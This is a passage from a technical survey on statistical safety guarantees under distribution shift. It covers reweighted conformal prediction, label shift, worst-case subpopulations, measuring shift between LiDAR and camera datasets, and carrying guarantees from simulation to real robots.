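On 13 public datasets, Sun and colleagues compared classifiers trained this way with classifiers trained on a ball with equal costs. The new method lowered average calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, by up to 36%. It raised worst-case AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by up to 48%. But the comparison favours the new method, because the test shifts came from the distributions it assumes or from altered versions of them. The rival's radius was also chosen by cross-validation on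 unshifted data, which gives no reason to choose a large one. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better radius rather than the unequal costs.

### Reweighting for covariate shift

A stronger assumption removes the adversary completely. In a covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same, so if engineers also know the likelihood ratio w(x) between deployment and calibration inputs, they know the whole deployment distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use this to restore coverage. For a new input x, they give the i-th calibration score the weight

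$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and assign the remaining weight, which belongs to the new case, to an infinite score. The threshold is the (1 − α)-quantile of this weighted distribution. If w is constant, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

For the shift to 40% night driving, a day case has a ratio of 0.6/0.99 ≈ 0.61 and a night case has a ratio of 0.4/0.01 = 40. Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration cases are from the night. For a new night case, the infinite score gets 40/1,040 = 3.8% of the weight, which is just under 5%, so a 95% set is still finite. If errors are larger at night, the set's threshold is the largest of the ten night errors. The chi-squared ball for the same shift needed about 6,200 cases.

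The price of weighting is a smaller effective sample size, for which a common formula is

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

Here it gives 61, so the 1,000 cases are worth about as much as 61 cases from the new distribution.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. In each of 5,000 random splits, they resampled the test data to favour some values of two inputs. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. They then estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from test inputs. If the classifier gives an input the probability p̂ of being a test input, p̂/(1 − p̂) is proportional to the likelihood ratio. Coverage with these weights was 91.0%, whether the classifier was logistic regression or a random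 forest.

The test was easy, though, because it had only five variables and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Tibshirani and colleagues had to clip the random forests' probabilities because the forests sometimes gave a test input a probability of 1, and therefore an infinite weight. Camera images have millions of dimensions, and a classifier could probably separate images of two cities almost perfectly, which would make most of the weights useless. Weights also can't make up for conditions that are absent from the calibration data. *KMM-CP* (2026), which presents another weighting method, says it is typically assumed that the calibration distribution covers every input that can occur in deployment.

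Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the dimension problem when the shift acts through a simple cause z, such as the time of day. If p(x|z) stays the same, only the ratio for z is needed. The night-driving example relies on this assumption, so it needs only two weights rather than a ratio for every possible image.

A guarantee that holds with high confidence for one particular calibration set is harder to get, because many bounds depend on the largest ratio. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the ratio is about 21 for a small group of inputs and 0.99 for the rest. Any bound that scales with the maximum effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21. Rejection sampling discards enough cases to shrink the set by that factor on average, since it keeps each case with probability w/21, where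 w is the case's ratio, so that the remaining cases follow the deployment distribution.

This is far too pessimistic. Given the two ratios, the group makes up only about 0.05% of calibration inputs and 1% of deployment inputs, and the effective sample size is still roughly 80% of the original. Ignoring the shift would lower coverage by at most about one percentage point. The paper therefore clips large ratios at a level that it chooses with a certificate, and works out when weighting gives narrower valid sets than rejection sampling.

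### Label shift

Under label shift, where p(y) changes but p(x|y) doesn't, the same weighting works with the ratio of the label probabilities (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that label shift degrades both coverage and calibration, and repair both by reweighting with unlabelled data from deployment.

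Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the label proportions because the classifier's error rates are known. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of children and mistakes 5% of adults for children. If it labels 22% of pedestrians in a new district as children, the true share of children, c, satisfies 0.9c + 0.05(1 − c) = 0.22, so c = 20%. If the share in the calibration data was 5%, children get a weight of 4 and adults a weight of 0.84.

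The error rate therefore rises from 5.25% to 6%. A total variation ball of radius 0.15 contains this shift, but the worst-case error rate within that ball is 20.25%. The calculation fails if children in the new district also look different, for instance because they wear school uniforms that were absent from the classifier's training data.

### Worst subpopulations of a minimum size

Often nobody knows the new mix of conditions in advance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) assumes only that the deployment population makes up at least a share α of the original one. Let Z be the attributes that define subpopulations, such as lighting, and suppose that the distribution of everything else given Z stays fixed. The worst case is then

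$$\sup\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}] : P_Z = \alpha\, Q_Z + (1-\alpha)\,Q'_Z\big\} = \text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid Z]\big),$$

where Q′ is the rest of the original population. To compute it, one ranks the conditions by their average loss and fills the share α with the worst ones first.

The condition on Q_Z is equivalent to bounding the likelihood ratio by 1/α. Raising night encounters from 1% of the total to 40% gives a maximum ratio of 40, so α = 2.5%. The worst 2.5% of the original encounters by lighting are the 1% at night plus 1.5% from the day, which is exactly a mix of 40% night and 60% day. The table compares sets that are each just large enough to contain this shift.

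| Set of distributions | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Total variation ball | 39% |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | 24% |
| Chi-squared ball | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio at most 40, any encounters | 2.8% |
| Likelihood ratio at most 40, by lighting only | 0.83% |

The fourth set has a lower worst case than the balls because it limits how much more common any encounter, including one that fails, can become. The last set is exact because the adversary can choose only between day and night. If Z were detailed enough to identify every failure, the worst case would return to 2.8%.

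The method can also start from a given limit and find the smallest share above which every subpopulation meets it. In this example, the share is 4.3% for a failure limit of 0.5%. A safety team may find this share easier to discuss than a divergence of 7.7.

However, a minimum size doesn't guarantee that a subpopulation is plausible. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, and a model predicts disease partly from whether the test was ordered. Because 27% of healthy patients were tested and 27% of sick patients were not, the worst 20% of each group consists entirely of tested healthy patients and untested sick patients, which implies a testing policy that no hospital would have.

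### Shifts in named mechanisms

Thams and colleagues instead ask the engineer to name the causal mechanisms that may change and to limit each change. For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a drive takes place at night, the shift adds an amount δ to the log-odds. A δ of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, which would raise the share of night driving from 1% to 6.9%. With several mechanisms, δ is a vector, and the set of allowed shifts contains every δ of length at most λ.

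Finding the worst δ is hard in general, so they approximate the average loss near δ = 0 by a quadratic function:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^{\top} g + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta.$$

For a simple shift in a single variable, g is the average covariance between the loss and that variable, given the variable's causes. Engineers can estimate g and H from the original data without computing likelihood ratios, and a standard algorithm finds the maximum quickly.

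The result is an estimate rather than a bound, and it can be much too low for large shifts. For example, a δ of 4.2 raises the share of night driving from 1% to 40%. The quadratic then predicts a failure rate of 0.32%, but the true rate is 0.83%.

Their vision experiment used a ResNet-50 classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. To know the true effect of each shift, they simulated attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick from a causal graph, then used a generative network trained on the CelebA face dataset to produce a face for each combination of attributes. The shift was a vector of 31 parameters, one for each attribute and combination of its causes, with a length of at most 2. They repeated the search for the worst shift on 100 validation sets.

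The shifts that the quadratic method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a representative case, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women who wore lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. The classifier apparently relied on both associations. None of 400 random shifts of the same length lowered accuracy as much. With a length limit of 8, the average drop was 23 percentage points.

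The quadratic method was compared with importance sampling, which reweights the data for each candidate shift and searches for the highest loss. The quadratic method found a more harmful shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. It also predicted the damage better, estimating an accuracy of 86.3% when the true accuracy was 87.4%. Importance sampling estimated 82.1% for the worst shifts it found, but the true accuracy was 88.9%, probably because it picked shifts whose reweighted estimates were too pessimistic by chance.

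This experiment compares two ways of searching the same set, so it doesn't measure the gain over a generic ball. Thams and colleagues say only that a ball around the joint distribution "may be overly conservative".

They also warn that if the named shifts leave out an important real change, the computed worst case may be "overly optimistic and misleading". Their model covers changes in how often attributes occur together, but not changes in how a face with given attributes looks, such as those caused by a new camera. In the car example, if only the share of night driving can change, the computed failure rate can never exceed 2%, even if every encounter happens at night. But if the detector misses 10% of obstacles on wet roads at night and the tests contained no such roads, the 2% limit is false. A generic ball with a large enough radius could have included that shift even if no one had thought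 of rain.

### Which shifts occur in practice

This danger is the main argument against structured sets. Cauchois and colleagues see no special reason to expect pure covariate shifts, and they also object that weighted conformal prediction requires a likelihood ratio that is hard to obtain in high dimensions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide evidence from census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained models in one place or period, tested them in another, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in p(x) and a part due to changes in p(y|x). They separated the two by comparing the populations on inputs common in both, where any remaining difference must come from p(y|x). Accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of training and test populations. Changes in p(y|x) explained more than half of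 the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, though the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%.

| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Health insurance coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Health insurance coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Reweighting the inputs would have reversed little of the performance loss in the first two cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the cause. Two people with the same recorded age, education and job may earn different incomes in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ.

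They expect such shifts to be rarer in vision, because an image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) takes the same view. If they are right, covariate shift is a reasonable model for the obstacle detector but a poor one for the trajectory predictor, because a pedestrian's next step depends on intentions and local habits that cameras don't record, as in the earlier example of the two cities.

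### Separate bounds for inputs and outcomes

Ai and Ren (2025), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, combine the two approaches. They use weights to correct for the change in p(x), which can be estimated from unlabelled deployment data. Those data contain no information about the change in p(y|x), so Ai and Ren use an f-divergence ball for that part alone. The threshold is a weighted quantile, as in Tibshirani and colleagues' method, taken at the raised level that Cauchois and colleagues' formula gives for a radius ρ. The method assumes that p(y|x) changes by at most ρ for almost every input x.

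The gain is easy to see with Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the divergences of the input shift and the change in p(y|x) add up. In a simulation with 50 input variables, Ai and Ren shifted the means of two inputs and changed p(y|x) by a divergence of 0.01. In the strongest setting, the input shift has a divergence of 0.64, so a generic ball needs a radius of 0.65. For 90% coverage, that radius requires the 99.994% quantile and about 17,000 calibration cases, but Ai and Ren had 1,000. Treating the two shifts separately lowers the required quantile to 93.7%, and the weights leave an effective sample of about 280 cases, which is more than enough.

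The results fit this calculation. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both covered less than 90%. The generic ball covered more than necessary and often returned infinite intervals, while the combined method came close to 90% when its radius matched the true one. The methods ranked the same way with a target of 80% on census incomes from New York and South Dakota, two studies of how people share COVID-19 news, and partly simulated data on students. Weighting alone covered less than 80% on all three, which supports Liu and colleagues' point that p(y|x) changes in this kind of data.

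The guarantee still depends on accurate weights. With no change in p(y|x), an average error of 0.1 in the normalised weights can reduce the guaranteed coverage by 5 percentage points. Ai and Ren offer a second version that also models the distribution of the scores for each input. Its coverage loss depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so it stays small if either estimate is good.

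A structured set isn't always smaller than a generic one. Suppose p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes only for the 2% of pedestrians near schools, by a divergence of 0.5. The joint distribution moves by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and a generic ball of that radius requires the 93.7% quantile for 90% coverage. Ai and Ren bound the divergence at almost every input, so their radius must be 0.5, which allows that much change everywhere and requires the 99.97% quantile.

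## Can the size of a shift be measured from sensor data?

All the guarantees described so far take the radius of the ambiguity set as given. One way to find it is to record sensor data in the new conditions and compute its distance from the test data. The result must be an upper bound on the distance between the test and deployment distributions, because an ambiguity set with too small a radius excludes the deployment distribution. Most common measurements give only a lower bound, or an estimate that can be too high or too low.

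### Sampling error in many dimensions

Engineers have only a finite sample from each distribution, and a sample of n images is itself some distance from the distribution that produced it. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that in d dimensions, with d above two, this distance is on average at most

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\hat P_n, P)\big] \le C\, n^{-1/d},$$

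provided that P doesn't have very heavy tails. If the error falls at this rate, halving it takes 2^d times as much data. The factor is 8 in three dimensions and about a thousand in ten. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the factor is a number with 925 digits.

A uniform distribution on a cube shows why no better rate holds in general. If we divide the cube into n equal small cubes, with sides proportional to n^(−1/d), and draw n random points, about 37% of the small cubes receive no point. Most of the probability in an empty small cube has to move a distance comparable to that cube's side to reach the nearest sample point, so the average distance moved over the whole distribution is also of order n^(−1/d).

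Fournier and Guillin leave the constant C unspecified, but *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit bounds. The error shrinks much faster for some distributions. If P has only two possible values, for example, it shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Street scenes fill only a thin part of pixel space, so their rate is probably better than the number of pixels suggests. But if scenes vary in twenty independent ways, halving the error could still take about a million times as much data.

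For a guarantee, it helps that sampling error makes the measured distance too large on average. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in averages over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, and picking the best function after seeing the samples can only increase that difference. For independent samples of sizes n and m, a standard concentration inequality then gives, with confidence 1 − b,

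$$W_1(Q,P) \;\le\; W_1(\hat Q_m,\hat P_n) + D\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1n+\tfrac1m\Big)\ln\tfrac1b},$$

where D is the largest possible distance between two inputs. This is a valid upper bound, but for images it is far too large. Take two samples of 10,000 small colour images in which every pixel value is independent noise between 0 and 1. Both samples come from the same distribution, so the true distance is zero. Yet even the two most similar images are more than 20 apart, so the measured distance is above 20 as well. The pixel noise in Kumar and colleagues' experiment gave a useful guarantee only up to a radius of about 0.1.

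Even an exact pixel distance would have limited value, since brightening an image slightly can produce a larger distance than erasing a pedestrian. For LiDAR, which uses laser pulses to measure how far away objects are, engineers must first define the distance between two scans, because each scan is an unordered set of points whose number varies.

### Distances between features

Researchers often compare images after a neural network has reduced each one to a list of features, usually the values in its second-to-last layer. The Fréchet distance describes the features of each dataset by their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

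$$D_F^2 = \|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2(\Sigma_P\Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\big).$$

This is the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. Other distributions with the same means and covariances are at least as far apart, so the Fréchet distance is a lower bound on their squared Wasserstein distance. For example, if a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability in testing and follows a standard normal distribution in deployment, both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1. Their Fréchet distance is 0, but their order-2 Wasserstein distance is 0.64. The Fréchet distance computed from data can also be too high, because the covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about two million separate entries, and with few images the errors in them usually inflate the result.

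The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two datasets' averages of any function in a fixed class of smooth functions. One can compute it from a similarity between features, such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)],$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. Its sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension, because smooth functions can't follow every gap between the sample points. For the same reason, the MMD can be small when the shift is large. With this k, half the MMD is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the features, and s times the MMD is a lower bound on their order-1 Wasserstein distance.

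Even an upper bound on the distance between feature distributions wouldn't limit the shift in the images, because a network can give very different images the same features. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the Wasserstein distance between the image distributions is at least the distance between the feature distributions divided by L.

### Classifiers that tell two datasets apart

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish test images from deployment images. Let B be the set of images that it labels as deployment images. On new images, half from each dataset, its expected accuracy is

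$$a = \tfrac12 Q(B) + \tfrac12\big(1-P(B)\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2a-1 = Q(B)-P(B) \le \mathrm{TV}(Q,P).$$

If a classifier tells the two distributions apart with 75% accuracy, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. The distance is exactly 0.5 only if no classifier could do better. If the accuracy is 50%, either the distributions are the same or the training failed to find a difference.

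An accuracy near 100% is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may have learned to recognise the noise pattern of a new camera, which could be harmless to the obstacle detector. The total variation distance is indeed close to 1 in that case, but a ball of that radius is too large for any useful guarantee.

### Distances between scores

A nonconformity score reduces each case to one number. In one dimension, the sampling error of the order-1 Wasserstein distance shrinks like n^(−1/2), so the upper bound above is no longer impractically large. If prediction errors never exceed 5 m and engineers have 1,000 independent cases from each distribution, the correction at 95% confidence is 27 cm. Reducing it to 2 cm, the radius in the earlier planning examples, takes about 187,000 cases from each distribution.

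Engineers need the true outcomes in deployment to compute these scores. But with labelled deployment data, they could recalibrate the prediction sets or measure the failure rate directly, without an ambiguity set. A score distance is more useful as a record of how much past shifts moved the scores. Correia and Louizos avoid the need for labels by enclosing the unknown score distribution between the smallest and largest scores over all classes. This keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

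### Matched recordings

Engineers can bound a Wasserstein distance without labels if they can record the same moment twice. Suppose two sensors on one car scan the same street simultaneously. Pairing the scans by time gives a transport plan between the two sensors' distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that any transport plan gives, so the average distance between paired scans is an upper bound on it. This average uses one number per pair, so with n pairs its sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2), however many points a scan contains.

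Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, 2023) built such a dataset but didn't use it for a bound. They recorded LiDAR scans and GPS tracks of autonomous race cars in Las Vegas, then replayed the same runs in a simulator. For 4,000 pairs of real and simulated scans, they computed two distances between the sets of points. The earth mover's distance measures how far the points in one set must move to match the other, using the best matching. The Chamfer distance adds up the distances from each point to the nearest point in the other set. They also trained PointRCNN, a LiDAR object detector, on the simulated scans and tested it on real ones. The last column gives its average precision, which summarises how many cars a detector finds and how many false boxes it draws.

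| Simulated scans | Chamfer distance | Earth mover's distance | Average precision on real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,333,682 | 17.322 | 38.2% |
| With 2 cm of range noise | 2,328,009 | 17.309 | 41.6% |
| With 20% of points removed | 2,288,593 | 17.324 | 37.6% |

Removing points reduced the Chamfer distance between simulated and real data eight times as much as adding noise did, but it didn't improve the detector. Huch and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the Chamfer distance's sensitivity to outliers, and they regard the earth mover's distance as confirming the detector results. That confirmation is weak because the three earth mover's distances differ by less than 0.1%, and three datasets can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings could match by chance.

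The average of 17.322 is an upper bound on the distance between real and simulated scans of these runs. It covers only differences in the sensors and their surroundings, because both datasets contain the same traffic, with one type of car on one track. The scans come from three runs, so the effective sample is much smaller than 4,000.

Huch and colleagues also plotted features that PointRCNN networks computed from real scans. Features from networks trained on real scans clustered separately from those of networks trained on simulated scans, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the networks had learned two different distributions. But features from the five networks trained on identical data also formed five separate clusters. Features from different networks aren't comparable, so the distance between features is meaningful only when the same fixed network computed them.

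### One detector on two sensors

The headline figure of Huch and colleagues' study is a gap of 14 percentage points, which compares two detectors on the same real scans. The full results show why a guarantee needs a different comparison:

| Training data | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| Simulated | 38.2% | 96.8% |

A guarantee applies to one fixed detector, so the relevant gap is between scores in the same row. The detector trained in simulation scores 59 points lower on real scans than on simulated ones. The detector trained on real scans scores 11 points higher on simulated scans, which have less noise and more scan points per car.

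Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, separate the two comparisons. They drove 7,800 km through six European countries with high-resolution and low-resolution LiDARs on the same roof, so weather, traffic and place were the same for both. To measure what they call the training gap, they compared two networks on the same sensor's data. The network trained on data from that sensor did better, by 7% in relative average precision on the high-resolution sensor and 6% on the low-resolution one.

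The inference gap compares the same network on both sensors. A network trained on high-resolution data scored 25% higher with the high-resolution sensor, so switching to the cheaper low-resolution one would lower its average precision by a fifth. A network trained on low-resolution data also scored 11% higher with the high-resolution sensor, although it wasn't trained on data from that sensor. A Wasserstein distance is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a sensor change that improves the detector from one that degrades it.

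More recent measurements show how much the result depends on the type of sensor and on how the data are processed. In *3DLabelProp* (Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2025), a segmentation network called SRU-Net assigns a class to every LiDAR point and is scored on the overlap between predicted and true labels, averaged over the classes. Trained on German data, it scored 58.6% on that dataset and 54.0% on a thinned version of the same scans. On an American dataset with two synchronised sensors, it scored 44.2% with a rotating 64-beam LiDAR but only 22.2% with a forward-facing solid-state one. Some of that difference may come from the narrower field of view, which contains a different mix of objects. When Sanchez and colleagues trained and tested the network on denser clouds, each merged from several consecutive scans, its score with the solid-state sensor rose to 61.7%. The sensors hadn't changed,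 so the raw data alone don't determine how much a shift affects performance.

Most comparisons are less controlled. In *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation for LiDAR Perception*, Triess, Dreissig and colleagues (2021) note that most related work compares entire datasets, which differ in place, sensor and often season at once. They consider the change from day to night unimportant for LiDAR, which provides its own light. That change is a major problem for cameras, as the 2026 measurements by Mahin and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues showed.

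### Car sizes in Germany and America

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) show in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* that a large loss of accuracy can have a simple cause. They trained PointRCNN on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and tested it on Waymo's data from three American cities. Its average precision for nearby, fully visible cars was 11.9%, compared with 85.3% for a detector trained on the Waymo data.

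The German detector found most of the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size. A box counts as correct only if the volume it shares with the true box is at least 70% of their combined volume. If a box lies inside the true one but is 20% too small in length and 10% too small in both width and height, the overlap is only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 65%, so the car counts as missed. When Wang and colleagues changed the detected boxes to the true sizes but left their positions unchanged, average precision rose to 77.1%.

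They then resized the cars in the German training data to match the average American length, width and height, and retrained the detector. This raised average precision from 11.9% to 53.3% without training on any labelled American scans, although they took the averages from the Waymo labels rather than from sales records. Fine-tuning on ten labelled American scenes raised it to 70.9%. Differences in average car size therefore explained much of the loss, but they would be hard to detect from a single distance between whole point clouds, because that distance also reflects buildings, trees and laser patterns.

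Average precision doesn't measure safety directly, either. The American detector did almost as badly in Germany, at 13.1% compared with 82.5% for the German one, but its boxes tended to be too large, so a planner that avoids them would keep more distance than necessary. The German detector's boxes in America tended to be too small, which breaks a contract that requires each box to enclose the obstacle.

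### Does distance predict lost accuracy?

Even a distance without guarantees could be useful if it reliably predicted how much accuracy a model loses. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). For each distance measure, they fitted a line relating distance to lost accuracy on artificially corrupted images, then used it to predict accuracy on natural shifts such as newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches.

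Assuming that accuracy stays the same gave an average error of 23 percentage points, and predictions from classifiers that tell the datasets apart were hardly better. Using the model's average confidence (the probability it gives to its top class) as the predicted accuracy requires no distance measure and gave an error of 9.2 points. MMD, with an error of 10 points, and the Fréchet distance both did worse.

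The best predictor was the difference of confidences, which is how much the average confidence falls between the original and the new images. If average confidence falls from 80% to 65% for a classifier with 76% accuracy, the simplest version predicts an accuracy of 61%. This version had an error of 7.2 points. Fitting a line first, as for the distances, reduced the error to 5.0 points.

When Guillory and colleagues predicted the effect of other artificial corruptions instead, the Fréchet distance did as well as the difference of confidences, with an error of 3.9 points. Distance can therefore predict performance when the line was fitted on similar shifts, but the same line doesn't work for a different kind of shift, so there is no general conversion from distance to lost accuracy.

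Confidence is also unreliable in the cases that matter most for a robust guarantee. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. Accuracy on it fell by 87 points on average, and the drop estimated from the difference of confidences was off by 39 points. When an obstacle detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box, so there is no confidence for that pedestrian to include in the average. Even the 5-point error on natural shifts is fifty times the failure probability in a contract that allows 0.1%.

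Later work has tried to overcome these weaknesses. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the tested model become increasingly unreliable under shift because the model's predictions are biased, and adds a foundation model as a second source of evidence. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a hypothesis test to compare the distributions of "suitability" scores from two samples. *ODP-Bench* (2025) is a common benchmark for methods that predict performance without labels, but it judges some of them only by how well their scores correlate with accuracy. A high correlation helps an engineer rank models or datasets, but it doesn't bound the failure rate on any one of them.

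Dis² (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) instead aims for an upper bound on the deployment error. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the tested one on nominal data and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment data. Suppose the tested classifier has a 5% error rate on nominal data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of nominal and 20% of deployment images. The bound is then 5% + (20% − 3%) = 22%, apart from sampling error. It holds if the classifier's disagreement with the true labels grows by no more than its disagreement with the critic, which nobody can check without deployment labels. *ODD* (2025) aims to improve on Dis² and evaluates both methods by their average error and by how often the predicted accuracy is no higher than the true accuracy. That frequency is useful evidence, but it may differ for shifts outside the benchmark.

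Without an assumption about p(y|x), unlabelled data cannot bound the shift in the joint distribution, because two deployment distributions with the same inputs but different correct answers produce identical unlabelled data. In the earlier example of the cardboard boxes, the distance between the old and new images is zero, but a detector that ignores the boxes will fail more often. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that p(y|x) stays the same.

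## Can a guarantee obtained in simulation be carried over to the real system?

Engineers test many robots and driving systems mainly in simulation, where ten thousand runs cost little and a crash harms nobody. The simulated runs supply the nominal distribution and the real runs the deployment distribution. Roboticists call the difference the sim-to-real gap. To carry a guarantee across it, engineers can repeat a few simulated runs on the real system, measure how much worse the real runs turn out, and require a safety margin in simulation larger than that difference.

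Suppose a warehouse robot must not touch the shelves. Let S be its smallest clearance during a simulated run, and R its smallest clearance when the real robot repeats the run with the same start, shelves and controller. If S is at least g and the real run loses at most g, the real robot can't hit a shelf. Therefore

$$\Pr(R<0) \;\le\; \Pr(S<g) + \Pr(S-R>g).$$

Suppose the engineers make 59 paired runs and set g to the largest loss of clearance they see, 12 cm. By the same calculation as for a clean test record, a new run loses more than this with probability at most 5%, at 95% confidence. Next they simulate 10,000 fresh runs, and the clearance never falls below 12 cm, which limits the first term to 0.03%, also at 95% confidence. The collision probability is then at most 5.03%, but with only 90% confidence, because either estimate could rest on unlucky data. A controller that passes the shelves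 with 5 cm to spare in simulation would fail this test, even though it never collides there.

The pairing is a transport plan from simulated to real clearances in which all but 5% of the runs lose at most 12 cm. The bound is therefore the earlier Lévy-Prokhorov worst case for a ball centred on the simulated clearance distribution, with a distance of 12 cm and a fraction of 5%.

The paired runs must cover the conditions of deployment. If the floor was dry in all 59 paired runs but is wet in 10% of runs in deployment, the bound rises by up to 10 percentage points, to about 15%. The paired runs must also measure the safety quantity itself. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, points out that a robot can place objects as accurately on real hardware as in simulation and still exceed its force limits.

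In this example, completing the 59 real runs without a collision would have been enough to bound the robot's collision probability at 5%, so the 10,000 simulations did not improve the bound. Simulation reduces the number of real trials only if engineers can reuse the measured gap, for instance for other controllers and shelf layouts. They can also measure the gap in an empty hall with virtual shelves, which makes the real trials safer even when it doesn't reduce their number.

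### One-step gaps on two real robots

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measure the gap between simulation and the real robot over a single time step, because a gap measured over a whole run depends on the controller that drove it. They send the robot to a random place, give it a random command and record the distance between its next state and the state that a simple model predicts. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the largest of N independent measurements is at least as large as a new one with probability at least 1 − ε.

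The experiments used the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory of small wheeled robots, and a four-legged robot. The model for both was a unicycle, a point that moves in the direction it faces and can turn. On the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave a gap of 0.198, which covers 99.5% of new steps at 95% confidence. On the four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave a gap that covers 97%.

Akella and colleagues then added random noise of up to this size to every step of the model and tested each controller on it in 500 random scenarios. For each robot, they kept one controller that was safe in at least 99% of simulated runs, at 95% confidence. Without further tuning, the Robotarium robot succeeded in all 40 random hardware tests, with both fixed and moving obstacles, and the quadruped succeeded in all 10. On their own, these hardware tests support a failure probability of at most 7% for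 the Robotarium robot and 26% for the quadruped.

The theorem covers one step, and its extension to whole runs is an informal argument. If a run lasts 200 steps and each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, 63% of runs will exceed it at least once. Limiting that chance to 5% per run by adding up the steps' probabilities would require a limit of 0.025% per step, which would take about 12,000 measurements. At ten seconds each, that is 33 hours of driving, which is practical for a small robot.

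More measurements wouldn't fix the noise model. Independent random errors largely cancel, so over 200 steps without feedback they add up to about 14 times the typical single error, but a robot with one worn wheel drifts the same way at every step, and its errors add up to 200 times a single one. A strict guarantee would have to hold for the worst sequence of errors within the gap. That would be demanding here, because the gap of 0.198 (in a norm that mixes metres and radians) is about twice the largest movement the Robotarium model can make in one step.

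The measurements also came from random commands at random places, whereas a controller visits some states and issues some commands more often than others, which is the closed-loop shift again. If the model is least accurate in tight turns and the controller turns tightly near every obstacle, far more than 0.5% of its steps may exceed the gap.

### A separate gap for each state and command

A single number g has to cover the states where the simulator is worst, even if it is accurate nearly everywhere else. A simulation-gap function g(x, u) gives a bound for each state x and command u. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, construct one in four steps:

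1. Choose grid points so that every state lies within a distance r of one of them.
2. At each point, run the simulator for one step 1,000 times with every command, and average the resulting states.
3. Fit a function that lies above the difference between this average and the model's prediction at every grid point, with an allowance for sampling error.
4. Raise the function by Lr, plus a second allowance for sampling error, to cover the states between grid points. Here L is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the simulator's average, the model and the fitted function.

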